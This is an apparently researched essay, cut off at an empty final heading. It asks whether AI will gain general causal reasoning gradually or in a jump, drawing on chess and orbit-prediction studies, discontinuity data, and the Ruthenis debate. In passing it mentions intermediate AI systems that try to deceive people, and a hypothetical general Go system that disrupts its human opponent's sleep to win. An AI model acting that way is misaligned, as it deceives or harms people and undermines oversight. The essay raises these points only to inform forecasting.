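# Will AI move from narrow skill to general causal reasoning gradually or in a jump, and what does the answer mean for AGI forecasts?

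## What is being asked, and what would count as a jump?

Domain competence is skill at tasks that resemble a system's training. General causal reasoning is the ability to work out what causes what in an unfamiliar situation, and to use that to predict the effects of actions. Artificial intelligence systems can be very good at the first and still be poor at the second. Researchers disagree about whether domain competence grows into general causal reasoning. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, depend heavily on the answer.

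Chess gives a small example of the difference. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a neural network to imitate the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, on more than 500 million positions. The network picks a move from the current board without searching ahead. On Lichess, an online chess server, it earned a rating of 1550 at ordinary chess, better than 48.5% of players. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start but keeps the aim of the game, it earned 1571. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. There the network's rating fell to 1178, better than only 8.4% of players. About 96% of its moves were still legal, so it could still apply the rules for moving pieces, but it had lost most of its skill at choosing good moves.

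This test is slightly unfair. The network's only input is a board position, so nobody could tell it that Black's aim had changed, and the result measures how well the play it had already learned works under the new aim. Still, a strong human player shown the same board without explanation would see that White had no king and start wondering what the game was.

### Three levels of causal question

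Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what you can infer about one thing from seeing another. The second, intervention, covers what happens if someone acts. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a past case if one thing about it had been different.

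The three can give very different numbers for the same event. Suppose a factory machine with a warning lamp overheats on 200 of 1,000 days. Heat lights the lamp on 180 of those hot days, and a faulty sensor also lights it on 80 of the 800 cool days. Heat stops the machine on 80% of hot days. On cool days the machine stops 5% of the time, whether or not the lamp is lit. The lamp has no effect on the machine. The factory records when the lamp lights and when the machine stops, but not the temperature, so heat is a hidden common cause of both.

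Judged by association alone, the lamp is an excellent predictor of stops. The machine stops on 148 of the 260 days when the lamp is lit (144 hot, 4 cool), or 57%, compared with 7% of the days when it is dark.

Now somebody rewires the lamp so that it is always on. The machine overheats exactly as often as before and stops on 200 days in 1,000, or 20%. Pearl writes this kind of forcing as "do", and the two calculations differ in one place:

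P(stop | lamp) = Σ P(heat | lamp) × P(stop | heat) ≈ 0.57

P(stop | do(lamp)) = Σ P(heat) × P(stop | heat) = 0.20

(The sums are over hot and cool days.) A lit lamp is evidence of heat if the sensor turned it on, but not if an electrician did.

Suppose the lamp was lit last Tuesday and the machine stopped. The counterfactual question is whether the machine would still have stopped if the bulb had been removed. It certainly would have, because the lamp played no part and whatever stopped the machine was still there. The three answers are therefore 57%, 20% and 100%, and a system that has learned only the correlation can give only the 57%.

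To get the other two it needs a causal model, a description of a system that says what would happen if some part of it were changed from outside. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use a standard version: a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. To force a variable, delete its own probability term and keep the rest, which is what happened to the lamp above. They also note that observed data in general do not fix the diagram. A record of two correlated variables fits "X causes Y" as well as "Y causes X", so another thousand days of the same factory log would not reveal that the lamp is idle. (Their main result is a proof that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model.)

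### Reasoning about one's own model

Suppose the factory manager believes the lamp stops the machine and takes out the bulb, but the machine stops anyway. The manager now needs meta-level epistemic reasoning, which means reasoning about one's own beliefs to find that a model of the world is wrong and build a better one. It involves four things.

- Noticing the failed prediction, instead of writing the day off as bad luck.
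- Locating the faulty assumption. The log might be wrong, or the bulb might have gone back in overnight, or the lamp might never have mattered.
- Choosing an informative test, meaning one whose result depends on which explanation is true. Switching the lamp by coin toss for a few months would do. If the lamp causes stoppages, they should come far more often on lit days; if it is idle, the rate should sit near 20% either way.
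- Forming a new concept. "Overheating" appears nowhere in the records, and no rearrangement of lamps and stoppages will produce it.

Causal reasoning and this ability overlap, most obviously in the choice of test, since a test is an intervention and its value depends on what each candidate model predicts. But each can occur without the other. Given the right diagram, a spreadsheet could compute the 20%, but it would keep giving that answer after the factory replaced the machine and the diagram became false. And a forecasting program can track its own errors and flag when they grow, with no account of what causes anything.

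Two studies of planetary orbits show something like this separation in trained networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that used the mass of a single body and ignored distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses,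 velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of this to the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so it had to learn which positions were near each other, and it learned this badly. They instead entered coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not compound, and gave the network only the last two positions. A linear readout of the network's internal activity then recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

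So a generic network can come to represent the quantity that drives the motion. It still cannot state the law, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and their readout worked because they already knew to look for force. People did all the meta-level work. They saw the failure, suspected the labels and the long memory, and varied each to check. The readout also doesn't show that the network could predict what would happen under a different law of gravity. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has found the mechanism should perform better outside its training data.

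### Measuring a jump

To judge whether progress is sudden, we need a way to measure suddenness. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI, offers one in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure substantially above its past trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

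AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of measuring a discontinuity in years. A measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, and had been rising by two units a year, reaches 800 with a new development. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The group notes discontinuities of more than ten years and counts those of a hundred years or more as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when it clearly departs from a well-established trend, because a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may only mean that nobody knew the trend.

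Chess programs are a milder example. AI Impacts reads their ratings as showing a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. Its separate case study, *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), puts the discontinuity at four years and dates it to 2008. Both figures are below the ten-year threshold, and part of the rise had little to do with better chess programming. The Swedish association that keeps the ratings moved some programs to much faster computers at about the time a strong new program entered the list, and AI Impacts attributes the rise to both.

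These numbers involve a lot of judgement, because researchers decide by eye whether a trend is linear or exponential and where it starts. If the measure in the worked example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same advance would equal ten years of progress, and the discontinuity would shrink to five. AI Impacts also excludes measures that go from zero to something, since every new thing does that once and a percentage increase from zero has no meaning. If present systems had no general causal reasoning at all, its first appearance would therefore fall outside the method, and the jump would have to show up in some broader measure with a history. AI Impacts regards large discontinuities as rare on measures with a history.

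A large discontinuity in this sense need not be a true break. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit (2022) distinguishes a step function, which passes from low to high with nothing in between, from a very steep slope that looks like a step from a distance. The difference matters to Kulveit because a slope, unlike a step, has intermediate systems, such as moderately general ones or ones that try to deceive people and are bad at it. Developers can study these systems, see the slope getting steeper, and slow down or stop.

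One commenter on the post objected that a system that went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours would count as continuous by this definition, but would be no more useful to anyone than a jump. The reply was that such a fast learner would probably have had remarkable precursors, and that a developer who controls the training run could halt it midway. Halting it works only if someone is watching and has decided beforehand when to stop. For practical purposes, then, the mathematical shape of the curve matters less than how long the intermediate systems exist compared with how long people take to react.

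Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the chart's horizontal axis. Kulveit distinguishes continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning effort. In the example of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, an apparent leap looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of dates.

### What might jump

People who argue about sudden progress often mean different things by it. A system's internal mechanism, its measured ability, or its effect on the world could change abruptly, and any of these can change without the others.

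Prediction scores alone would not have revealed the change of mechanism in the orbit networks. When Liu and colleagues gave a network 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force only roughly (about 0.9). With two past positions, the pattern reversed. They call the switch a phase transition, but they compared separately trained networks, which doesn't show how fast one network might change as it learns. The networks given more positions predicted orbits better because an ellipse fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Judging by prediction error alone would therefore favor the networks that encoded the force less accurately.

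Measured ability depends on the opponents used to measure it. Against Lichess players, the chess network did only slightly worse at Chess960, where it was better than 42.9% of players, than at ordinary chess, where it was better than 48.5%. In a six-player tournament against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, it dropped from third place at ordinary chess to fifth at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the starting pieces hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish still searches for good moves. Differences like this could make a curve of ability show a jump or hide one.

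Smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects on the world. AI Impacts considers boats that improve steadily until one day they can reach the next island, which suddenly changes what people can do. A technical jump can also happen without a clear jump in value. Nuclear weapons sharply increased explosive power per unit of mass, but did not obviously do the same for cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts offers a theoretical reason to expect value to change more smoothly than technology. People who see a valuable threshold coming will spend more and more to cross it, until the expense offsets much of the gain. The group is unsure how well history supports this argument.

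### Three cases

"Present methods" here means training large neural networks, especially large language models (LLMs). LLMs learn to predict text, then usually get further training to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. The cases below differ on how those methods will affect AI's general causal reasoning.

| Case | What it says about present methods | What an observer would see on the way |
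|---|---|---|
| Gradual | They acquire general causal reasoning by degrees. | Results on unfamiliar problems climb over successive systems, and many systems cope with mildly strange situations while failing at stranger ones. |
| Threshold | They build up to a point at which general causal reasoning appears abruptly. | Domain competence keeps rising while results on unfamiliar problems barely move, until they shoot up within one or two generations of systems. |
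| Persistent gap | They keep improving at what they do well and never acquire general causal reasoning, so progress on it waits for a new method. | Systems become superhuman in more and more fields, and results on unfamiliar problems improve only where training has come to cover them. |

The three cases can be hard to tell apart. A gradual rise over a few months would look like a threshold to anyone who tests systems once a year. Until a threshold is reached, the threshold and persistent gap cases predict nearly the same results, so a long period without improvement on unfamiliar problems is evidence against the gradual case but doesn't show which of the other two is true.

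## Is general reasoning a single mechanism that a system either has or lacks?

A jump is most plausible if a single mechanism produces all general reasoning. A system without that mechanism would have no general reasoning, however much information it had stored, and a system with it could in principle work out anything. Results on unfamiliar problems would then stay flat until some training run produced the mechanism. If "general reasoning" is instead a name for many partial skills, a jump is much less likely.

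Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, infers from comparisons with other animals that human brains have some central ability to learn fields that evolution never prepared them for, and to make plans that cross from one field to another. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, but can learn far more kinds of things. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with honeycomb reinforcement inside. AlphaGo could plan only in legal Go moves, but a general system trying to win at Go might learn that its opponent was a human who needed sleep, learn how telephones work, and arrange a call in the middle of the night before the match.

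Much of Yudkowsky's argument concerns how much mental work different skills share. Driving a red car takes the same work as driving a blue one. He suspects that many skills that look unrelated also share a lot of work, so a system that gained the shared part would improve in many fields at once. He doesn't think this holds everywhere. Superhuman Go, for example, turned out not to need general intelligence, contrary to some serious predictions. He also doesn't insist on a single mechanism. The human advantage might come from several new algorithms, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain, and an AI might one day be more general than people are.

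### The argument for a binary property

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, makes a stricter claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He argues that general intelligence is binary, meaning a system either has it or lacks it. He begins with two analogies to show that such a property is at least possible.

One analogy for general reasoning is Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. A pocket calculator with fixed buttons can't. If it had memory it could read and write, and could choose its next step based on what it found there, it could run a chess program, a weather model or a simulation of any other computer. Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing, because a machine either can imitate every other machine or can't.

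The other analogy is with probability theory. If you put numbers on your beliefs and accept a few sensible requirements, such as that two valid routes to a conclusion give the same number, you have to follow the standard rules: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Ruthenis takes this to show that reality may allow only one way of having some abilities, and he thinks reasoners who break the rules malfunction badly.

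His analogies with computing and probability are meant to show that general intelligence is all-or-nothing and the same in everything that has it. The probability analogy supports this less well than the computing one, because people follow the rules of probability to varying degrees, even though there is only one set of rules. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance has broken them, but will probably forecast only slightly worse than a consistent colleague.

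Ruthenis says generality consists of being able to build and understand any abstraction, which people do by grouping parts into new wholes. A series of chess moves becomes a strategy, for example, and a mass of traders becomes a market. The new whole follows different rules from its parts, as a ball does from its particles. He thinks people can do this for any abstraction, with pen and paper if it won't fit in their heads, and that any capable agent would need the same ability. The world is too big to fit inside any mind, so an agent has to work with summaries, and it can't know in advance what kind the next problem will need.

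Ruthenis argues that building abstractions is useless without a planner that can use them. Suppose you lost all memory of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and someone then told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. You would win easily. You might play practice games in your head, but you wouldn't start with random moves, because you could tell from the rules that the centre square is probably valuable. For Ruthenis, general intelligence is the planning algorithm that makes this possible, one that can use a newly formed concept straight away, with no practice. A planner that handles only familiar kinds of concept would need training or trial and error for each new kind, so it could never expand its own range of concepts.

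The analogies don't establish this last step, which is the important one. They show that some properties are binary, but determining whether planning with new concepts is one of them requires studying actual minds and machines.

### Ready-made modules with slots to fill

Ruthenis argues that LLMs can learn new things, but only of kinds that their training has prepared them to learn, which would explain why they seem to contradict the picture by coping with new things all the time. In his example, a prompt sets a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", equal to −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. A model answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that name used as a variable. He thinks training has built something like a small mathematics engine, with a list of variables and a slot for each name and value. The model puts "vulpnftj" in one slot and −1 in the other.

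He supposes that everything else an LLM does works the same way. A module for solving arithmetic equations sits above the one for naming variables, followed by one for equations of many kinds and then one for mathematical reasoning in general. Other trees of modules cover philosophy, physics or literary analysis. A prompt selects the modules and fills their slots, and there are so many combinations that one fits nearly every request.

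Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle problems one has no stored skill for. According to Ruthenis, the LLMs of 2023 had a vast amount of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence. In this account, training builds the modules, and the finished model can fill them but can't make new ones. The chess network whose play collapsed at Horde fits this description fairly well.

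He concedes, though, that a model that has learned a hundred programming languages may be able to handle any programming language, and that one that has mastered a hundred board games may manage the next. He accepts that this approach, taken far enough, leads to general intelligence, but objects that it may be ruinously expensive. So in practice the difference between filling slots and making new modules is partly one of cost, which can fall gradually.

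Some of Ruthenis's readers doubted that the fluid part was zero even then. One pointed to in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The same reader cited papers reporting that general learning procedures form inside LLMs. Ruthenis answered that these weren't general in the sense he meant, but he didn't rule the possibility out. He put the chance that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already a weak general intelligence at under 2%.

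### Why outside tests might miss it

Ruthenis expects a system with a new general-reasoning mechanism to behave at first almost exactly like one without it. The mechanism might get little of the network's computing capacity, and the rest of the system might seldom use it or often override it with older learned behaviors. The system would also have to learn how to direct it. He compares this to early humans, who had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilizations.

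It is unclear how long this would last. He worries that LLMs already have far more stored skill and computing power than a minimal general reasoner needs. If a developer found a way to encourage general reasoning even slightly, the component might go from forming to dominating within a few steps of one training run.

Behavioural tests of general reasoning tend to be either inconclusive or too demanding. If a model plays a newly invented game well, the game may resemble two or three that it has already seen. Even a modest scientific discovery might not be conclusive. An LLM has read both physics and biology, so it could combine an idea from each without forming any new concept, whereas a biologist would have to work out the physics from scratch. Inventing a whole field of science would be convincing, but most people can't do that either, and Ruthenis thinks a system that could would already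 be too dangerous to test.

This makes his view hard to refute. If success on anything short of a new science can count as interpolation, years of success would leave the theory untouched. In the discussion under the essay, however, he endorsed a test that avoids both problems:

- Pick an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses, so that a model can't absorb it from general knowledge of the world.
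- Train the model only on material from before some date.
- Guide it through the discoveries that mathematicians have made since then, in steps small enough for an ordinary mind.

The full distance should be too great to cover in one step, so that the model would have to form new concepts, keep them in working memory and build further concepts on them. A model that could only recombine old material should get stuck after a few steps. The result would therefore bear directly on his theory, even though the task wouldn't require genius.

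Even if general reasoning is binary, an AI that gains it may not be dangerous right away. One reader asked whether humans have general reasoning, and Ruthenis said nearly all do. Since nearly all humans are unable to take over the world, the reader saw a decent chance that an AI's jump would end at or below human level, where people could still study the system. Ruthenis agreed this was possible in theory, but he expected developers to miss the moment and keep training unless they had much better tools for reading a network's internal workings.

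### The threshold for computers is very low

The essay's most thorough critic, a commenter called cfoster0, used its Turing analogy to argue against it. The bar for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours', can run any program. General-purpose computers passed this bar decades ago, and no higher bar of that kind matters in practice. Everything people have gained from computers since then has come from gradual increases in memory and improvements in programs.

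If minds resemble computers in this respect, many animals and old neural networks have already crossed the threshold for general reasoning, and they differ from us in how much they have learned to do with it. Ruthenis had noted that both of his analogies involve low thresholds, but he doesn't seem to have seen that this counts against his conclusion.

Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that a system also needs a planner that can use whatever abstractions it builds. cfoster0 answered with AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Because it covers every computable model of the world, no planner could be more general in Ruthenis's sense.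 But no real computer can run AIXI, and cfoster0 knew of no cut-down version whose practical gains matched its generality, so the bottleneck was evidently not the lack of a general planner on paper.

Ruthenis thought that if a simple general algorithm worked well at small scale, programmers would have found it long ago and would use it for everything. In his view, such an algorithm is useful only when it builds on a complicated world model and a large stock of learned habits. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens his position, because a planner that needs so much learned material could become useful gradually as that material accumulated.

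### Degrees of generality

Animals were the other main point of dispute. Ruthenis argued that an animal learns about a new fruit by tasting it, and gets the concept and the habit of eating or avoiding it together, whereas a human can learn a game from a description alone. cfoster0 replied that animals have no language in which to receive a description, so we can't infer anything about their planners from their failure to learn from one. cfoster0 suggested that animals may plan much as we do but with poorer concepts, in which case language and culture would explain the human advantage without any extra mechanism. Ruthenis answered that nothing could have language and culture without already having the mechanism, and the two agreed to leave it there.

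He also argued that if human minds were just another bundle of special skills, some animals should do clever things we could never understand, and we should find parts of the universe permanently baffling. Yet he thought we seem able to model any animal we study. cfoster0 replied that people did find the world baffling at first, and that it took centuries of pooled observations and better instruments to understand it.

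Another reader tried to decide which real minds have this all-or-nothing property, and kept switching between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and LLMs do. Memory and speed vary continuously, and accumulated knowledge varies only a little less smoothly. Writing and mathematics let people think about more kinds of problems long after human brains had stopped growing. I find this more persuasive than the theoretical exchanges because it points to intermediate cases that a strictly binary view should rule out.

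Still, gradual improvement can produce something that looks very much like a threshold. One commenter on the essay illustrated this with a geometric series. Suppose each useful idea leads on average to r further ideas, each of those leads to r more, and so on. Starting from one idea, the total is

S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Multiplying by r gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = 1, and S = 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1.

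| Further ideas per idea (r) | Total ideas (S) | 1/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

Raising r by 0.09 takes the total from 2 to about 2.4 if r starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 100 if r starts at 0.9. (The commenter's list skips from 0.9 to 1, so the total for 0.99 is calculated from the formula.) Somebody who watched only the total would see slow progress and then a sudden jump, and might well conclude that the system had acquired a new mechanism, even though the only change was that r kept rising.

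There is a threshold at r = 1, where the chain stops dying out and only time, memory or some other limit can end it. But systems just below the threshold are already impressive, unlike a computer missing its last essential part. Someone tracking 1/S could see the threshold coming, since 1/S falls in a straight line to zero as r rises to 1. However, nobody knows how to measure r for a mind, or whether one number could describe it.

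Another reader accepted that universality is binary but still expected no jump, for similar reasons. Universality might appear when several steadily improving qualities passed some level, while abilities kept rising smoothly. Ruthenis thought that a system able to build chains of its own concepts would enter a new feedback loop, improving itself by thinking. The reader noted that AI already helps researchers build better AI, and saw no obvious reason for the new loop to be much stronger than the existing one.

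Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI timelines, had much the same disagreement with a commenter. Cotra didn't expect developers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would cause a sudden jump in generality. The commenter was surprised, and regarded the ability to automate AI development as a central example of such a core, because a system that had it could acquire many other abilities far more easily. Cotra answered that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work, and that later ones would take over more and harder parts. She thought this could happen quite fast, but didn't expect a long period of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

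Cotra and Ruthenis agreed that one ability could make many others easier to acquire, but disagreed about whether it arrives all at once. Cotra's view also allows for very rapid change, so such change could show that Ruthenis was right only if it followed a long period in which the ability concerned barely improved.

### The bear case, and how it has aged

In 2023 the output of LLMs made Ruthenis nervous, even though he thought they lacked a mechanism for general reasoning. He expected AGI to need one substantial design breakthrough and to arrive in under ten years. By March 2025, in *A Bear Case*, he was much less impressed. He now thought LLMs were competent only at problems whose solutions are in their training data and at problems very close to those. He believed that no known way of improving them would reach AGI and that a different approach would emerge, probably in the 2030s. He roughly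 estimated that AGI was five to fifteen years away, which moved the far end of his range from 2033 to 2040.

Ruthenis makes the best-known argument that general reasoning is a binary property, but for present methods he belongs to the persistent gap case. He expects the jump only after someone finds a new method, and then expects that by default everyone dies in less than a year. Even readers who shared his doubts about LLMs called that overconfident. Another reader, who did not share those doubts, noted that the rate of improvement changed by less than a factor of two when transformers replaced the previous kind of language network. A takeover within a year of the new idea, after years of little progress, would need the rate to change by something like a factor of eight.

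He complicated the binary picture further in a September 2025 comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Using LLMs for mathematics and programming had made him surer than ever that they would not scale to AGI, and he saw no reason to think they were on a sliding scale towards it. But he asked readers to imagine an unfathomably large flowchart that listed what a general intelligence would do in every possible situation. It would behave like an AGI without containing the mechanism for general reasoning, and a smaller flowchart would behave like a worse AGI. He regarded LLMs as approximations of this sort. Even so, he gave about a 20% chance that they would become good enough to transform or destroy the world, perhaps by automating AI research.

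If that can happen, a system's outward abilities come in degrees, whatever mechanism produces them. The mechanism would still affect what an AI could do on a given budget, but forecasters could no longer treat its absence as proof that AGI-like effects were far away.

Several predictions in *A Bear Case* are now open to checking.

He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. The hardest tier appeared only in July 2025, after he wrote. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) gives the best score at launch as about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. His date was about nine months too early for that tier, even though he was bearish about AI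 progress.

He also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that the pattern would continue through GPT-6. Zvi described GPT-5 as only an incremental improvement on OpenAI's other recent models, but on trend and far better than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI gives scores on an index that combines many benchmarks in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year up to GPT-5 and 16 a year after it, so progress on the index did not slow down. This counts against his prediction but doesn't settle the matter, because he was talking about models trained with vastly more computing power, and version numbers no longer track computing power. He had also predicted "meaningless benchmark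 jumps".

Ruthenis's claims about long tasks have fared worse. He wrote that LLMs were still as bad at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models when he wrote. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond that. Ruthenis had objected that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. That is true, but it explains a high score better than a sixteenfold rise on similar tasks. He later said that LLMs might become transformative within the decade if the trend held to tasks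 of more than a month, which is still roughly ten times longer than METR can reliably measure.

Finally, he expected the probability of rival views to fall to almost nothing by the end of 2025, but other people, at least, still took them seriously. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about early AGI spread in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Expert opinion is weak evidence about mechanisms, though, and it had shifted the other way only a year before.

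Ruthenis mainly forecasts that LLMs will be only useful tools in the 2030s and that AGI will need a different approach. Neither forecast can be checked yet. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he listed some observations, and another reader complained that this amounted to waiting until LLMs were already AGI. But his post also says that if AI solved mathematics, which could happen before AGI, this might invalidate the rest of his predictions. He never defined "solved", but success on a benchmark whose problems have known answers falls well short of it. The original mathematical results that AI systems have produced in 2026 are harder for him to dismiss.

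## Do the histories of technology and human evolution suggest a jump?

Nobody can yet tell by inspecting a mind whether its general reasoning comes from one mechanism, so both sides also argue from history. If most technologies improve steadily, AI probably will too, unless it differs from them in some important way. People who expect a jump often answer that intelligence has already produced one, when humans became much more capable than the other apes.

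### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers first collected inventions that sounded sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and a public bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they chose measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They then measured the size of any jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented.

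Ten events clearly broke from an established trend by more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
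| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 (for a military payload) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

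AI Impacts' *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* adds five clear jumps, each worth ten to a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy or sparse for this to mean much. Some famous inventions are missing. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in the American syphilis figures, partly because deaths were already falling fast.

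### How steady progress can produce a jump

The 1919 flight is probably the most useful case for thinking about AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how it happened. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed the ocean in 1903 at its top speed of about 30 mph, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time planes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so a single crossing added sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed to the record.

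The ballistic missile was even less likely to raise the speed record gradually. It coasts for most of its flight, so it has to go very fast to cross the Atlantic. Grace calculates that the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots, whereas the previous record for a military payload was 288. She thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

AI might be in a similar position if general causal reasoning is like an aeroplane's range. Systems could keep improving in particular fields and still be unable to do a whole job in unfamiliar conditions. Once their causal reasoning was adequate, they would start doing that job with the speed and knowledge they had already gained. Their causal reasoning could have improved in small steps throughout.

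AI Impacts considered a version of this argument in its assessment of a jump near AGI. Its example was a self-driving car that, by the time it is safe on all roads, may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. The group was unconvinced because new technologies often replace old ones without a large jump, and people can usually combine their own abilities with a machine's before it can do everything, as drivers already do when they use computers to navigate. It said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. It wrote this before finishing the historical study, and the flight and the missile now look like two examples. The point about combining abilities still applies to AI, though. Unlike a ship's captain, who couldn't make use of an aeroplane's speed, a scientist can use a language model's knowledge and supply the causal reasoning.

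Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for a jump caused by a new mechanism. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. Fat Man, the second atomic bomb used in war, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes that the bomb depended on newly discovered physics, that governments realized late that it was possible and then spent enormous sums, and that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. The geometric series in the previous section also describes a chain reaction, but this doesn't establish whether minds work the same way.

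The Great Eastern shows how much depends on the choice of trend. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which is about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds that the tonnage of British warships fits a different curve well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. If you cube the tonnage and take the reciprocal, you get c × year + d, a straight line that falls to zero in about 1869, so the formula predicts an infinitely large ship in that year. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of curves of this kind, and even a larger ship couldn't have been much further ahead, because the curves soon reach every size. But shipbuilders apparently took about forty years to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. So an accelerating trend can look like a series of jumps to someone who expects exponential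 growth, and it can also end well before it reaches the values its formula predicts.

Progress often stays fast after a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace counts 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump shouldn't assume that the old, slower rate will resume.

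### Are large jumps rare?

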